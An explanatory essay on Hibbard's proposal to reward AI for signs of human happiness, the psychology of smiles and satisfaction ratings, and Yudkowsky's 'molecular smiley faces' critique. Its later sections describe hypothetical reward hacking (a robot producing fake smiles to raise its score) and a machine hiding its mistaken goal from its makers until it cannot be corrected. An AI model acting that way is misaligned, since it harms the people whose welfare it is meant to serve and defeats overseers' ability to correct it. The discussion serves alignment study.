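# Smiles and reported satisfaction as goals for AI that values human happiness

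## The proposal to build machines that value human happiness

One proposal for making very intelligent machines safe is to build them to pursue human happiness. No instrument measures happiness directly, so such a machine has to rely on outward signs, such as a smile, a cheerful tone of voice or a satisfaction rating. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early and fairly concrete version in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would receive a reward whenever people showed it. Critics replied that a powerful machine might produce the signs of happiness without the happiness. The dispute continues, partly because companies now train widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the approval people express.

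Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between felt happiness and signs of happiness, which usually occur together. Felt happiness is the pleasant experience itself, which other people can only infer. Other people can observe signs of happiness, such as smiles.

### How a machine learns from rewards

Suppose a company sells a household robot that cooks, tidies and makes conversation, and wants the robot to keep its owner happy. The engineers decide to reward the robot when the owner smiles.

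The robot first needs a way to tell a smile from other expressions. Writing rules for this by hand is hard because faces and lighting vary. In supervised learning, engineers instead collect labelled examples, such as 10,000 photographs that people have marked "smiling" or "not smiling". A program with many adjustable numbers predicts the label of each photograph, and a training procedure repeatedly changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. After enough rounds, the program can label new photographs, usually correctly if they resemble the ones in the collection. No one gives the program a definition of a smile, so it applies whatever rule the training produced. The engineers know only that this rule mostly agrees with the labellers on the pictures they have checked.

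The engineers then have the robot's camera send a picture of the owner to the smile detector every few seconds. A smile scores +1, a frown −1 and anything else 0. This score is called the reward, and training adjusts the robot to increase it. The term doesn't imply that the robot enjoys anything.

Reinforcement learning is the procedure that does this work. The robot tries various actions, and those that more reward follows become more likely in future. No teacher marks the correct action, as the labellers marked the correct answer for each photograph, so the robot has to find good actions by trial and error. It usually aims at more than the next reward. A common target is the sum

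G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. A γ near 0 makes the robot short-sighted and a γ near 1 makes it patient. Patience brings a difficulty. If the robot cooks breakfast, mends a shelf and tells a joke, and the owner smiles that evening, which action earned the smile? Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and Hibbard gave it a good deal of attention.

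The owner's smiles are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the robot pursues in place of the owner's feelings, which are what its designers care about. A proxy is unavoidable because the camera can record the owner's face but not the owner's feelings. Smiles work well enough as a proxy while the robot can raise the count only by being useful. But a polite smile at a bad dinner adds as much to the count as a delighted one, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to raise the count.

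### Hibbard's design

Hibbard expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years, and he thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of thirty years was too optimistic. He pictured such machines developing in internet servers, where one or a few enormous minds would talk with billions of people at once. The column condensed Hibbard's book draft *Götterdämmerung* (2001), which Kluwer published in 2002 as *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

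Engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, voices and body language. The column does not specify a training method, though supervised learning, as in the smile detector, is the obvious candidate.

Next the engineers "hard-wire", in Hibbard's word, the result as the innate emotional values of a second, more complex machine. This machine then receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard used "emotion" for any built-in value that guides learning, and he called this one love. The nearest human equivalents are a baby's unlearned liking for food and warmth. In the household example, the smile detector is the simple machine and the robot is the complex one. However much the complex machine learns about people, its score still comes from the simple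 one, so any mistake in the simple machine's recognition of happiness becomes part of the complex machine's goal.

Hibbard also proposed that intelligent machines should learn to forecast human happiness, as investors' learning programs already forecast the prices of securities, and use the forecasts as emotional values. The machines could also forecast measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth. The full design therefore uses more than smiles, although health and wealth are also measured quantities and therefore proxies.

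Finally, the machine acts on its forecasts. A robot choosing between cooking a curry and inviting the owner's sister to dinner would estimate how much happiness each would bring and do whichever came out higher. A year after the column, Hibbard's conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* explained how forecasting helps with credit assignment, the problem of linking an act to its reward. Animal brains, he wrote, have a known mechanism for doing this when the delay between the two is short and predictable, but real delays are often long. A mind that can simulate events, as a chess player does when thinking ahead, can run through an act and its result within moments, and the ordinary mechanism then works on the simulation. Hibbard suggested that consciousness is such a simulator. This is speculation, as he signals with "I think", and the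 safety proposal does not depend on it, because any sufficiently good model of people's reactions would serve.

### Why values instead of laws

The best-known alternative at the time was the set of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942: do not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm; obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; protect your own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Hibbard objected that any set of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts, which is why human societies need judges. He argued that the laws would no longer restrain the machines if they judged their own cases, and that human judges would be overwhelmed by the complexity of problems that minds far beyond theirs were working on. He compared the attempt to expert systems, earlier AI programs that followed a fixed list of hand-written rules, which he thought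 could never cover the variety of real situations. In the column, he had compared a machine governed by such laws to a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

On this account, a mind learns judgement, and what it learns depends on what reinforces it, so the designer should work on the reinforcement. Hibbard chose human happiness as the reinforcement because, as democracy assumes, people are the best judges of their own interests. The machine would not need a theory of what is good for people, since their reactions would guide it.

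This reason is attractive, but it supports the design less than it first seems to. A voter considers a choice and can explain or reverse it, whereas a person's expression may change before they have considered anything. Trust in people's judgement is at least as good a reason to ask them what they want as to watch their faces. Hibbard moved from one to the other without comment. He also wrote that it "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines to learn to recognise happiness.

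Hibbard wanted the machines to have no interests of their own. Natural selection made animals and humans selfish, but he argued that engineers need not make machines selfish too. He thought doing so would be very dangerous, because people would not understand such a machine's thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs. In the later paper he allowed one exception. A machine that serves people will come to have some interests of its own, such as more accurate simulations, because these help it predict and bring about happiness. Hibbard considered such interests safe because they derive from human interests and remain subordinate to them. This argument holds only if the reward tracks human interests. If the reward tracks smiles, the machine's derived interests will serve the production of smiles, and more accurate simulations will make it better at producing them.

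Hibbard wanted governments to require this design. Like Bill Joy, who wrote a widely read warning about robots and other self-replicating technologies, he doubted that any country would ban intelligent machines, since few voters would give up the prospect of wealth without work. But he thought the public would support a rule that all intelligent machines must love all humans, much as it supports safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He expected companies to resist, because they would prefer machines that maximise profit. He also thought that people were responsible for the happiness of the machines, which could not safely pursue it themselves. He hoped that minds without ego would be happy anyway.

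### The safeguards in the original proposal

Hibbard's proposal included precautions against simply maximising a happiness score, and a fair account of the later criticism has to consider them. He warned against using average human happiness as the reward, because it might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose four people rate their happiness at 8, 8, 8 and 2 out of ten, which gives an average of 6.5. If the fourth dies, the average rises to 8, though nobody is any happier. Using the total instead avoids the problem in this case, because the total falls from 26 to 24. But if the scale includes negative numbers, the death of a person at −2 raises the total as well.

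Instead of an average, Hibbard offered the image of a mother who loves her children, values each one, and puts her energy where it is needed. An engineer might read this as an instruction to give the most weight to the people who are worst off, and to count a death as a loss instead of dropping the dead person from the calculation. However, Hibbard gave no formula, and the image can also mislead. A mother whose feverish child smiles at her still calls the doctor, because she cares about the child and the smile is only part of her evidence about how the child is doing. A machine whose reward consists of recognised happiness has no separate concern for how the person is doing.

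Hibbard also considered that love usually includes a wish to be near the loved one, and that a machine with that wish could become a nuisance or worse. He therefore suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract their company without forcing itself on them. The slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, from his talk on the book, includes the same precaution, that the machines should "leave us alone when we want".

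Hibbard's precaution closest to the later debate was that machines should balance immediate gratification against people's best long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves. The sum G shows how a designer could attempt this. Suppose that the robot can pour its owner another large whisky, which will bring a smile now (+1) and three frowns tomorrow (−3 in all), and count each day as one step. With γ at 0.1, the whisky is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the robot pours it. With γ at 0.9, it is worth 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, so the robot does not. A high γ can thus stop a machine from pleasing people now at the expense of their later happiness. It does not change what counts as a smile, however, and a plan that secured a smile every day for fifty years would score extremely well whatever it involved.

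Hibbard relied on education to handle conflicts in which making one person happier would make another less happy. Humans would teach at least the first machines, which would be good students because they wanted to please their teachers. He added that the teachers should be sane people with good will towards others.

### An earlier version in fiction

More than fifty years before the column, Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) described machines that set out to make people happy and did it badly. Moskowitz (1966) reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, places the story in conversation with Asimov, saying that Williamson kept the well-meaning robots but looked at them from another side.

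In the story a scientist named Sledge, whose discovery has helped to wreck his planet in a war, builds black "humanoids" under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over all work, then take away the kitchen knives, the sewing needles, the boys' footballs and any novel about unhappy people. When a stranger tries to shoot Sledge, the humanoids explain that many men have needed brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis to be happy under the Directive. They operate on the stranger, who afterwards grins from his bed and whispers that he likes them. Sledge tries to change the Directive but fails, because he had designed the machines to protect it from human meddling. Years later they operate on him as well, and he wakes up admiring whoever invented them. Underhill, a salesman who had helped him, sees this and quickly says he is perfectly happy so that they will not operate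 on him too.

This story is not evidence about real machines, but it separates two cases that the later debate often treats as one. Sledge may well feel content after his operation, and the reader is troubled by how the machines made him so. Underhill feels terror but reports happiness. The humanoids follow a directive, so Hibbard could fairly have used them as an example of what goes wrong with laws. Yet a reward for observed happiness would not obviously have protected either man, since it would favour Sledge's cheerful face and Underhill's cheerful words.

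Hibbard revised his design after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, criticised it. The critique raises two questions that the original safeguards leave open. The first is whether the machine will learn to recognise happiness in living people, rather than anything that resembles its training examples. The second is whether, if it does, it will produce signs of happiness, such as smiles, by improving people's lives, when there may be a quicker way to produce them.

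## What smiles and reported satisfaction tell us about happiness

Hibbard expected simple machines to learn fairly easily to recognise happiness in faces and voices. Psychologists who counted smiles at moments when people had good reason to be happy have found that the two match less closely than he assumed. Surveys that ask people how happy they are don't rely on facial expressions, but they have problems of their own. All of this research is about how closely smiles and survey answers match happiness when no machine is optimising for them.

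### Sign, feeling and welfare

A waiter near the end of a double shift smiles at every table without feeling happy. A widower smiles sincerely during delightful evenings with a new friend, who is quietly emptying his savings account. Few people would say that the widower's life is going well, and he wouldn't say so either if he opened his bank statements. He has felt happiness, but his welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, is poor. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare includes anything besides felt happiness, but even those who think it doesn't can point to the misery ahead of him.

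People can also be happy without smiling. A chess player in the middle of a winning attack may be happier than she has been all week and show nothing on her face. Feelings, in turn, don't always reflect how well a person's life is going, since a patient may feel wretched throughout the treatment that saves his life. A machine that counts smiles can therefore misjudge both how people feel and how well their lives are going. Most of the research is about whether smiles match feelings, because researchers can at least ask people how they feel.

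### Smiles at the bowling alley and on the podium

Bowling is useful for studying smiles because bowlers face the pins when the ball hits them and then turn round to their friends. If smiles simply express pleasure, they should appear when the pins fall, but if they are mainly messages to other people, they should appear after the bowler turns round. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, watched 1,793 balls and found that players often smiled while looking at and talking to others, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, players rarely smiled at the pins and often smiled at their friends. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2015), in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, report that the chance of seeing a smile was 42% while bowlers were interacting with someone and 4% while they were not.

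Kraut and Johnston also watched pedestrians, who smiled far more when talking (62%) than when not (12%), and only slightly more in fine weather than in bad. Ice hockey fans also smiled more when socially involved, but they smiled when things went well for their team too, so the event itself had some effect. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut later compared the human smile to the bared-teeth displays that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation.

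A strike in a casual game may not bring much happiness, however, and a count of smiles does not record how the bowlers felt. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) addressed both problems by studying Olympic gold medallists during the awards ceremony. According to Crivelli and colleagues' summary, the winners smiled up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals or greeting the spectators, but only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3% while listening to the national anthem. Some of the medallists later described their feelings, and they reported similar happiness throughout. So their happiness stayed roughly constant, while their smiling depended on whether they were interacting with other people. The reports relied on memory, which is a weakness, and people are expected to look solemn during an anthem. But that expectation is also part of the finding, because it shows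 that a convention can remove nearly every smile from very happy people.

Defenders of reading happiness from smiles reply that researchers have to look for the right kind of smile at the right moment. They look for the Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise and wrinkle the skin around the eyes while the corners of the mouth lift. Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) examined photographs from the judo competition at the Athens Olympics and found Duchenne smiles on 29 of 40 fighters who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match. Matsumoto later wrote that the study filled a gap in the research, because earlier support for the link between expressions and emotions had come from laboratories.

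Crivelli and colleagues objected that a sports photographer had taken the pictures unsystematically, and that the analysis did not separate winners who were greeting the crowd from winners who were not. They filmed judo matches themselves and coded the faces frame by frame. Of 55 winners at a Spanish championship, 8 produced a Duchenne smile within seven seconds of victory, all while interacting with the audience. Among 119 winners in international competitions, 21% produced a Duchenne smile. Exhaustion may have prevented some smiles, since the fighters had just finished a hard bout and 46 of the 55 Spanish winners had their mouths open. But 7 of the 26 who won medals showed a Duchenne smile, compared with 1 of the 29 who won only a preliminary match, as one would expect if a bigger victory brings more joy and more joy brings more smiles.

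The judo studies measure how often happiness produces a smile. A machine has to infer happiness from a smile, and the accuracy of that inference also depends on how often people smile when they are not happy. Suppose the household robot's owner is happy half of the time, and smiles in 30% of the happy moments and 10% of the others. Three-quarters of the smiles then come from happy moments. When guests arrive, the owner smiles politely, including in 30% of the moments when they are not happy. Now only half of the smiles come from happy moments. Since the owner is happy half of the time anyway, a smile no longer helps the robot infer whether the owner is happy, even though it detects smiles as accurately as before.

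*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on happiness and five other emotions. It found that most studies do not report how often an expression occurs without its emotion, so researchers know little about how often people smile when they are not happy. On how often an emotion comes with its expected expression, the review cites a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2018), which pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. Averaged over the emotions, people showed the expected expression in 19% of the episodes. That is more than chance would produce, and Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry information. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* includes the sentence "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". This applies even to the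 Duchenne smile, which people can produce deliberately when they are not happy.

Other researchers think a test of six facial expressions is too narrow. Keltner and colleagues (2019) count more than twenty expressions when they include the voice and body as well as the face. Their claim is more relevant to Hibbard's design, which used all three. Barrett and colleagues answer that the evidence on the additional emotions is much thinner and does not weaken their conclusions.

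In some of this work, facial expressions of happiness are more consistent than those of most other emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* compared photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Happiness was one of only three emotions, out of 13, that the actors portrayed with moderate consistency. But actors train to make feelings clear to strangers, and even so, people who rated the photographs judged them differently once they had read the scenario.

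### Laughter from an electrode

Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1998) reported in *Nature* that they had accidentally made a patient smile during brain surgery. The patient, AK, was a 16-year-old girl with severe epilepsy. Before removing the tissue that caused her seizures, the surgeons applied a current to 85 sites on her brain to avoid damaging anything important. *The secrets of mirth control* (Singh, 1999) reports that stimulating an area the size of a postage stamp near the top of her head made her smile. A stronger current made her giggle, and a still stronger one made her laugh loudly. AK also felt merry, and each time she attributed it to whatever she was looking at, as when she told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

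AK reported that she felt mirth when she laughed, but it is less certain that the current caused the mirth directly. *Neural correlates of laughter and humour* (Wild, Rodden and colleagues, 2003) cites a BBC film in which she said that the situation was not funny, "but it was funny because I was laughing". She may have felt amused because she noticed herself laughing.

*Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who was treated in sessions on two days. Electrical stimulation of her left frontal lobe made her laugh six times. She could not identify anything funny, but she said it felt as if somebody were joking with her. The laugh appeared to be her usual one, and sometimes the doctors and technicians joined in. She seems to have felt amused as well as laughed, though nothing in her life had become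 funnier or better.

At other sites in the brain, an electric current produces smiles or laughter without the feeling. *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient whose right cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner surface of the brain, was stimulated. A weak current lifted the left side of the patient's face, and a stronger one lifted both sides. The patient smiled and laughed but felt no amusement.

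Illness can also make people laugh without feeling happy. Gelastic epilepsy is a rare form of epilepsy in which laughter is the main symptom of a seizure. According to Wild and colleagues, some patients feel exhilarated during the attacks and others feel nothing pleasant. The laughter usually looks mechanical, but it can pass for normal, and one patient won a "happy baby" contest. Brain damage can also cause uncontrollable laughter unrelated to the person's mood. The neurologist Kinnier Wilson described a man who, after two strokes, laughed more when the war news was more serious. Conversely, some people with Parkinson's disease have normal feelings but faces that appear emotionless.

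Such patients would rarely be in front of a smile detector in a kitchen, so they hardly change its error rate in ordinary use. But their cases show that the smile and the feeling depend on partly separate brain processes, so something can change one without first changing the other.

### How well machines read faces

Software that recognises happiness must detect what the face is doing and infer what the person feels. Published accuracy figures often cover only the detection.

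Barrett and colleagues report that programs for detecting facial muscle movements agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on laboratory pictures where the face was well lit and seen from the front. They also report that 38 programs in a 2017 competition, trained on a million images, had accuracy below 83% on pictures from everyday life. Their scores on F1, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1, were below 0.65. F1 combines the share of a program's detections that are right with the share of real movements that it finds.

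Suppose that 25 of 100 pictures show a raised cheek, and that a program finds 16 of them, misses 9 and wrongly reports a raised cheek in 9 others. Its accuracy is 82%, but its F1 score is only 0.64, because F1 doesn't count the 66 pictures it correctly labeled as having no raised cheek.

Those figures describe older software, which Barrett and colleagues expected to improve, and newer methods do extract more information from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) describes an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan that identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish people's emotional experiences. The researchers then ran a neural network, a trained program like the robot's smile detector, over 45,231 videos of people's reactions to see which muscle movements made up each dimension. This is better evidence for expression reading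 than a test of six posed faces.

Better detection does not make the second job, working out what the person feels, any easier. A program that detected raised cheeks perfectly would still detect a Duchenne smile on a host who was only being polite. To learn what the host feels, the program needs examples in which someone already knows the feeling, and Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure in the brain or body that reliably identifies an emotion. Researchers therefore have to rely on observers' judgements or people's reports about themselves, and a program that matches these perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

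### Asking people how happy they are

A machine could ask people how happy they are instead of reading their faces. Researchers ask in two main ways. A life-satisfaction question asks people to rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments during the day to record how they feel just then, and researchers average the answers.

Experience sampling and life-satisfaction scores measure different things. Experience sampling comes closer to measuring how happy people feel, while a life-satisfaction score reflects a judgement that may take in their hopes, their marriage and how their friends are doing. A mother with a newborn may record tiredness and irritation at prompt after prompt and still rate her life at 9. A designer who wants a machine to raise "reported happiness" has to choose between the two measures, and the choice could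 determine whether the machine recommends having children.

Both methods also depend on honest answers. In Williamson's story, Underhill lies to the humanoids out of fear, and people often tell milder lies. A diner tells the waiter that a disappointing meal was lovely, or an unhappy employee gives the manager's survey a 9.

Even when people answer honestly, there is a mathematical problem, which Bond and Lang (2019) set out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Survey answers are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels of happiness without measuring the distances between them. "Very happy" is above "pretty happy", but researchers can't tell from the answers how far above, or how much happiness varies among people who tick the same box. To say that one group is happier on average than another, they have to assume something about those distances.

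Suppose that happiness in group A follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 (the standard deviation measures spread), and that happiness in group B follows one with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. B seems happier. Now replace each person's happiness h with eʰ, where e is about 2.718, and move the boundaries between the survey's boxes in the same way. Everyone keeps the same place in the order and ticks the same box as before, so no survey answer could tell the two versions apart. But for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of eʰ is

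e^(μ + σ²/2)

which comes to e⁷, or about 1,097, for A and e^6.5, or about 665, for B. Group A is now the happier one. A has more people at the extremes, and the new scale gives great weight to those at the top. Bond and Lang show that some transformation of this kind can reverse the ranking of two bell curves whenever their spreads differ.

One reasonable reply is that the new scale is far-fetched, since each extra point on the old scale is now worth more than all the points below it together. Another is to compare medians, because the median person in B is happier than the median person in A on any scale that keeps the order. But the first reply depends on a judgement about what happiness is like, which doesn't come from the survey. The second doesn't help a machine that maximises total or average happiness, because those quantities depend on the distances between points on the scale.

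Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict what they do, using surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. The lower a person's rating, the more likely they were to later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, or to need a hospital visit. The relationship was close to a straight line, and a single rating predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

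This is strong evidence that the answers contain real information. A straight line also suggests that people space the numbers fairly evenly, so the step from 3 to 4 matters about as much as the step from 7 to 8. That makes the more extreme scales harder to believe, but it does not refute Bond and Lang, because the chance of leaving a job is not itself a measure of happiness, and equal changes in that chance need not reflect equal changes in happiness.

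Changes in a person's ratings over time can also be hard to interpret. A woman might rate her life at 7, then at 4 after losing the use of her legs in an accident, and at 6 two years later. She may have adapted and actually feel better than she did just after the accident. Or she may be using the scale differently, because she now compares herself with other patients instead of with friends from her running club. Both can happen together, and her rating alone doesn't show which did. Researchers can look for changes in scale use by asking people to rate the life of the same fictional person at different times. If her rating of that person changes, her use of the scale has probably changed too. The test assumes that she still imagines the fictional life in the same way, but an accident might change that as well.

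An AI system may also try to predict how satisfied people would say they are, without asking them. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, could predict life satisfaction, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the links with income and health. They were less accurate for countries that appear less often in their training data, and the paper traced part of the error to the models' reliance on similarities of wording. Such a system would misjudge some populations more than others, and its designers might not notice if they tested it mainly in their own country.

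### What a valid measure guarantees

Psychologists call a measure valid if it measures what they intend it to measure. They usually support a claim of validity by showing that high scores correlate with doing well on other things that should go with happiness, as in Kaiser and Oswald's surveys. By that standard, life-satisfaction questions do fairly well, and smiles do worse but better than nothing.

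The correlation between reported satisfaction and happiness holds among the situations that researchers studied. For example, hotel guests who rate their stay at 9 have probably had a better time than guests who rate it at 6, so it is sensible for a traveller to use ratings when booking. If one manager then starts offering a free drink to anyone who gives a 10, the ratings rise but the rooms stay the same. The earlier correlation was real, but it came from hotels that did not reward high ratings, and it never implied that every way of raising ratings would improve the stay. The same limit applies when companies train AI systems on users' satisfaction scores.

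A traveller uses the rating to choose among hotels that already exist. A machine whose goal is the rating chooses among all the situations it could bring about, so the link between rating and happiness must hold in every one it might select. Those could include situations like AK's, in which an electric current caused the laughter. Neither the bowling alley counts nor the national surveys tested the link under such conditions.

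## Whether a machine would learn the right category of smile

A machine built to Hibbard's design must recognise smiles before it can get any reward from them, and it does so with a rule learned from examples. Yudkowsky's first argument against the design is that this rule could classify every example as people do and still count as smiles some things that nobody would want a machine to make.

Yudkowsky made the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), having circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006. In it he quotes Hibbard's column and asks whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it would, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected, and the two argued on public mailing lists for ten days. Yudkowsky then set out his reasoning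 at greater length in a blog essay, *Magical Categories* (2008).

### Many categories fit the same examples

A set of labelled pictures does not determine how to label a new one. For example, a picture two pixels wide and two pixels high, with each pixel black or white, can take 2^4 = 16 forms. A category is a choice of which pictures belong to it, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures "yes" or "no", the other six can be labelled in 2^6 = 64 ways, so 64 categories agree with the teacher's labels. For any one of the six, 32 of these categories include it and 32 leave it out. A learner that gives every category equal weight therefore has no basis for choosing a label for the eleventh picture.

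Yudkowsky calculates that a picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65536) possible categories. Each new labelled picture halves the number of categories that fit the labels, so 10,000 labelled photographs leave 2^(2^65536 − 10,000) categories. A learner with no preference among categories would need a label for every possible picture to identify the right category.

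Real learners need far fewer labels because they favor some categories over others. A smile detector, for instance, tends to give the same label to pictures that look alike. Researchers call this built-in preference an inductive bias. The labels eliminate the categories that contradict them, and the inductive bias determines which of the remaining categories the learner adopts, which may not be the one the teacher had in mind.

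Yudkowsky illustrates this with two small sets of examples. In training, the machine sees three smiles with the label "yes", and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car with the label "no". Later, when it has become far more intelligent than people, it meets eleven new things. Two of the categories it might have learned are these:

| | Smiles on human faces | Anything shaped like a smiling face |
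|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 smiles | yes | yes |
| Training: 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | no | no |
| New: 1 smile | yes | yes |
| New: 2 molecular smiley faces | **no** | **yes** |
| New: 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 tiny factories | no | no |

Both categories match all the training labels, and many others do too. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to label the eleven new things, and all of them are consistent with the training labels.

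Yudkowsky (2006) emailed Hibbard an earlier version of the example, in which the training set had dogs instead of frowns. The category "human face" would also have fitted every label in that version, but the frowns in the later version rule it out. A teacher could also rule out molecular smiley faces by adding some labeled "no", but would have to think of them first.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could think of enough cases. If the molecular smiley face were ruled out, the next problem might be a very realistic miniature sculpture of a face, or a tiny program with a happiness counter set to an enormous number. Some new cases also raise considerations that did not affect how the old cases were labeled. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could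 not teach a machine how to settle that dispute, because no one in ancient Greece was on life support.

The right label can also depend on what the category is for. Someone sorting paintings would label the *Mona Lisa* as smiling. Hibbard would exclude painted smiles because he knows what he wants his machine to do, but the training photographs do not include that information.

### Why rare mistakes could matter

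A kitchen contains no molecular smiley faces, so mistaking them for smiles matters only once a machine can make things to suit its detector. Suppose a molecular smiley face takes a million atoms. One gram of carbon would then be enough for about 50 million billion of them, or roughly six million for every person alive. If each one counts as a smile, making them would add more to the machine's score than any improvement in human life could.

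Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, one of the emails to Hibbard, argued that it would be too late to correct the machine once it started making molecular smiley faces. While the machine is too weak to make them, nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns weigh very little against so many tiny smiles.

This step assumes that the machine makes no smaller mistakes of the same kind on the way. A household robot might first draw smiling faces on paper plates and hold them up to its own camera, and its engineers would notice. One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested that a machine might give no such warning, because the smiles its makers can offer are trivial beside those it could produce later, so it would gain by not alarming them. But this requires a machine that plans far ahead and understands how its makers would react. A less capable machine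 would still reveal its mistake, and the engineers could learn from it, but they would learn only about that mistake and would still have to guess what the next one would be.

### The story of the tanks

Yudkowsky used a story about camouflaged tanks to illustrate the problem. Researchers working for the US Army take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of the photographs, and it labels the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests the network on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

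The story of the Army network may never have happened. In their 2006 emails, both men described the network as a real Army project. But in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky says he has come across several versions of the story and never found an original source, and he offers it as a parable that may or may not be fact. The story is therefore not evidence of how often networks fail in this way.

The story is still a useful illustration because its researchers were careful. They followed standard practice and kept back half of their photographs for a test. The test could not expose the mistake because its photographs came from the same days as the training ones and had the same link between tanks and clouds. A difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it meets later is called distribution shift. It also happens in practice. For example, language models predicted life satisfaction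 less well for countries that appeared little in their training data.

Yudkowsky argued that a bigger network would not have helped, because even one the size of a planet could have learned the weather from the same photographs. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they would have thought the network stupid for learning to find tanks. This argument is convincing for a network that knows only those photographs. But a learner that already knew a lot about armies might guess that people who photograph camouflaged tanks are interested in the tanks, and Hibbard's best reply relies on such a learner.

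### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, thought the smiley-face example failed for trivial reasons. He pointed out that he had never proposed using neural networks like the Army's. He also wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people, they will also be able to build one that recognises human expressions more accurately than any person. Such a recogniser would not misclassify molecular smiley faces.

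Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that Yudkowsky's scenario is contradictory because its machine is intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

Hibbard made his strongest reply in an email of 15 June 2006. He argued that people depend on one another to classify things in the same way, and that they mostly do, since otherwise they would not understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about ambiguous cases and that no machine could match everybody. But he held that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and that they would not count a molecular smiley face as one.

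This reply is better than the charge of contradiction. No parent shows a child a molecular smiley face and explains that it isn't a happy person, yet any adult who hears of one knows this at once. Human learners, at least, can correctly classify a case that their examples never covered. A child faces as many possible categories as a machine does, so the number of categories alone doesn't show that the machine would learn the wrong one. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that a machine's inductive bias would differ from a child's in a way that matters. Possible reasons include the fact that children have human brains and faces of their own.

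### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had confused two abilities. Telling two pictures apart is easy, because a computer can compare them pixel by pixel. Deciding whether both belong in the category "smile" is a different ability, because neither picture is labeled with the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but denied that it would therefore classify them as Hibbard wished. He suggested that Hibbard replace "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard accepted the new wording and thought that his machine would meet it.

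The distinction defeats the charge of contradiction, as Hibbard's own design shows. In the 2001 column, the complex machine takes its reward from a simpler recogniser, and it may learn to interpret faces far better than that recogniser does. A household robot could identify its owner's smile at a bad dinner as merely polite and still receive a reward of +1. By 2006 Hibbard was defending a recogniser with superhuman accuracy, which was better than the one he first described.

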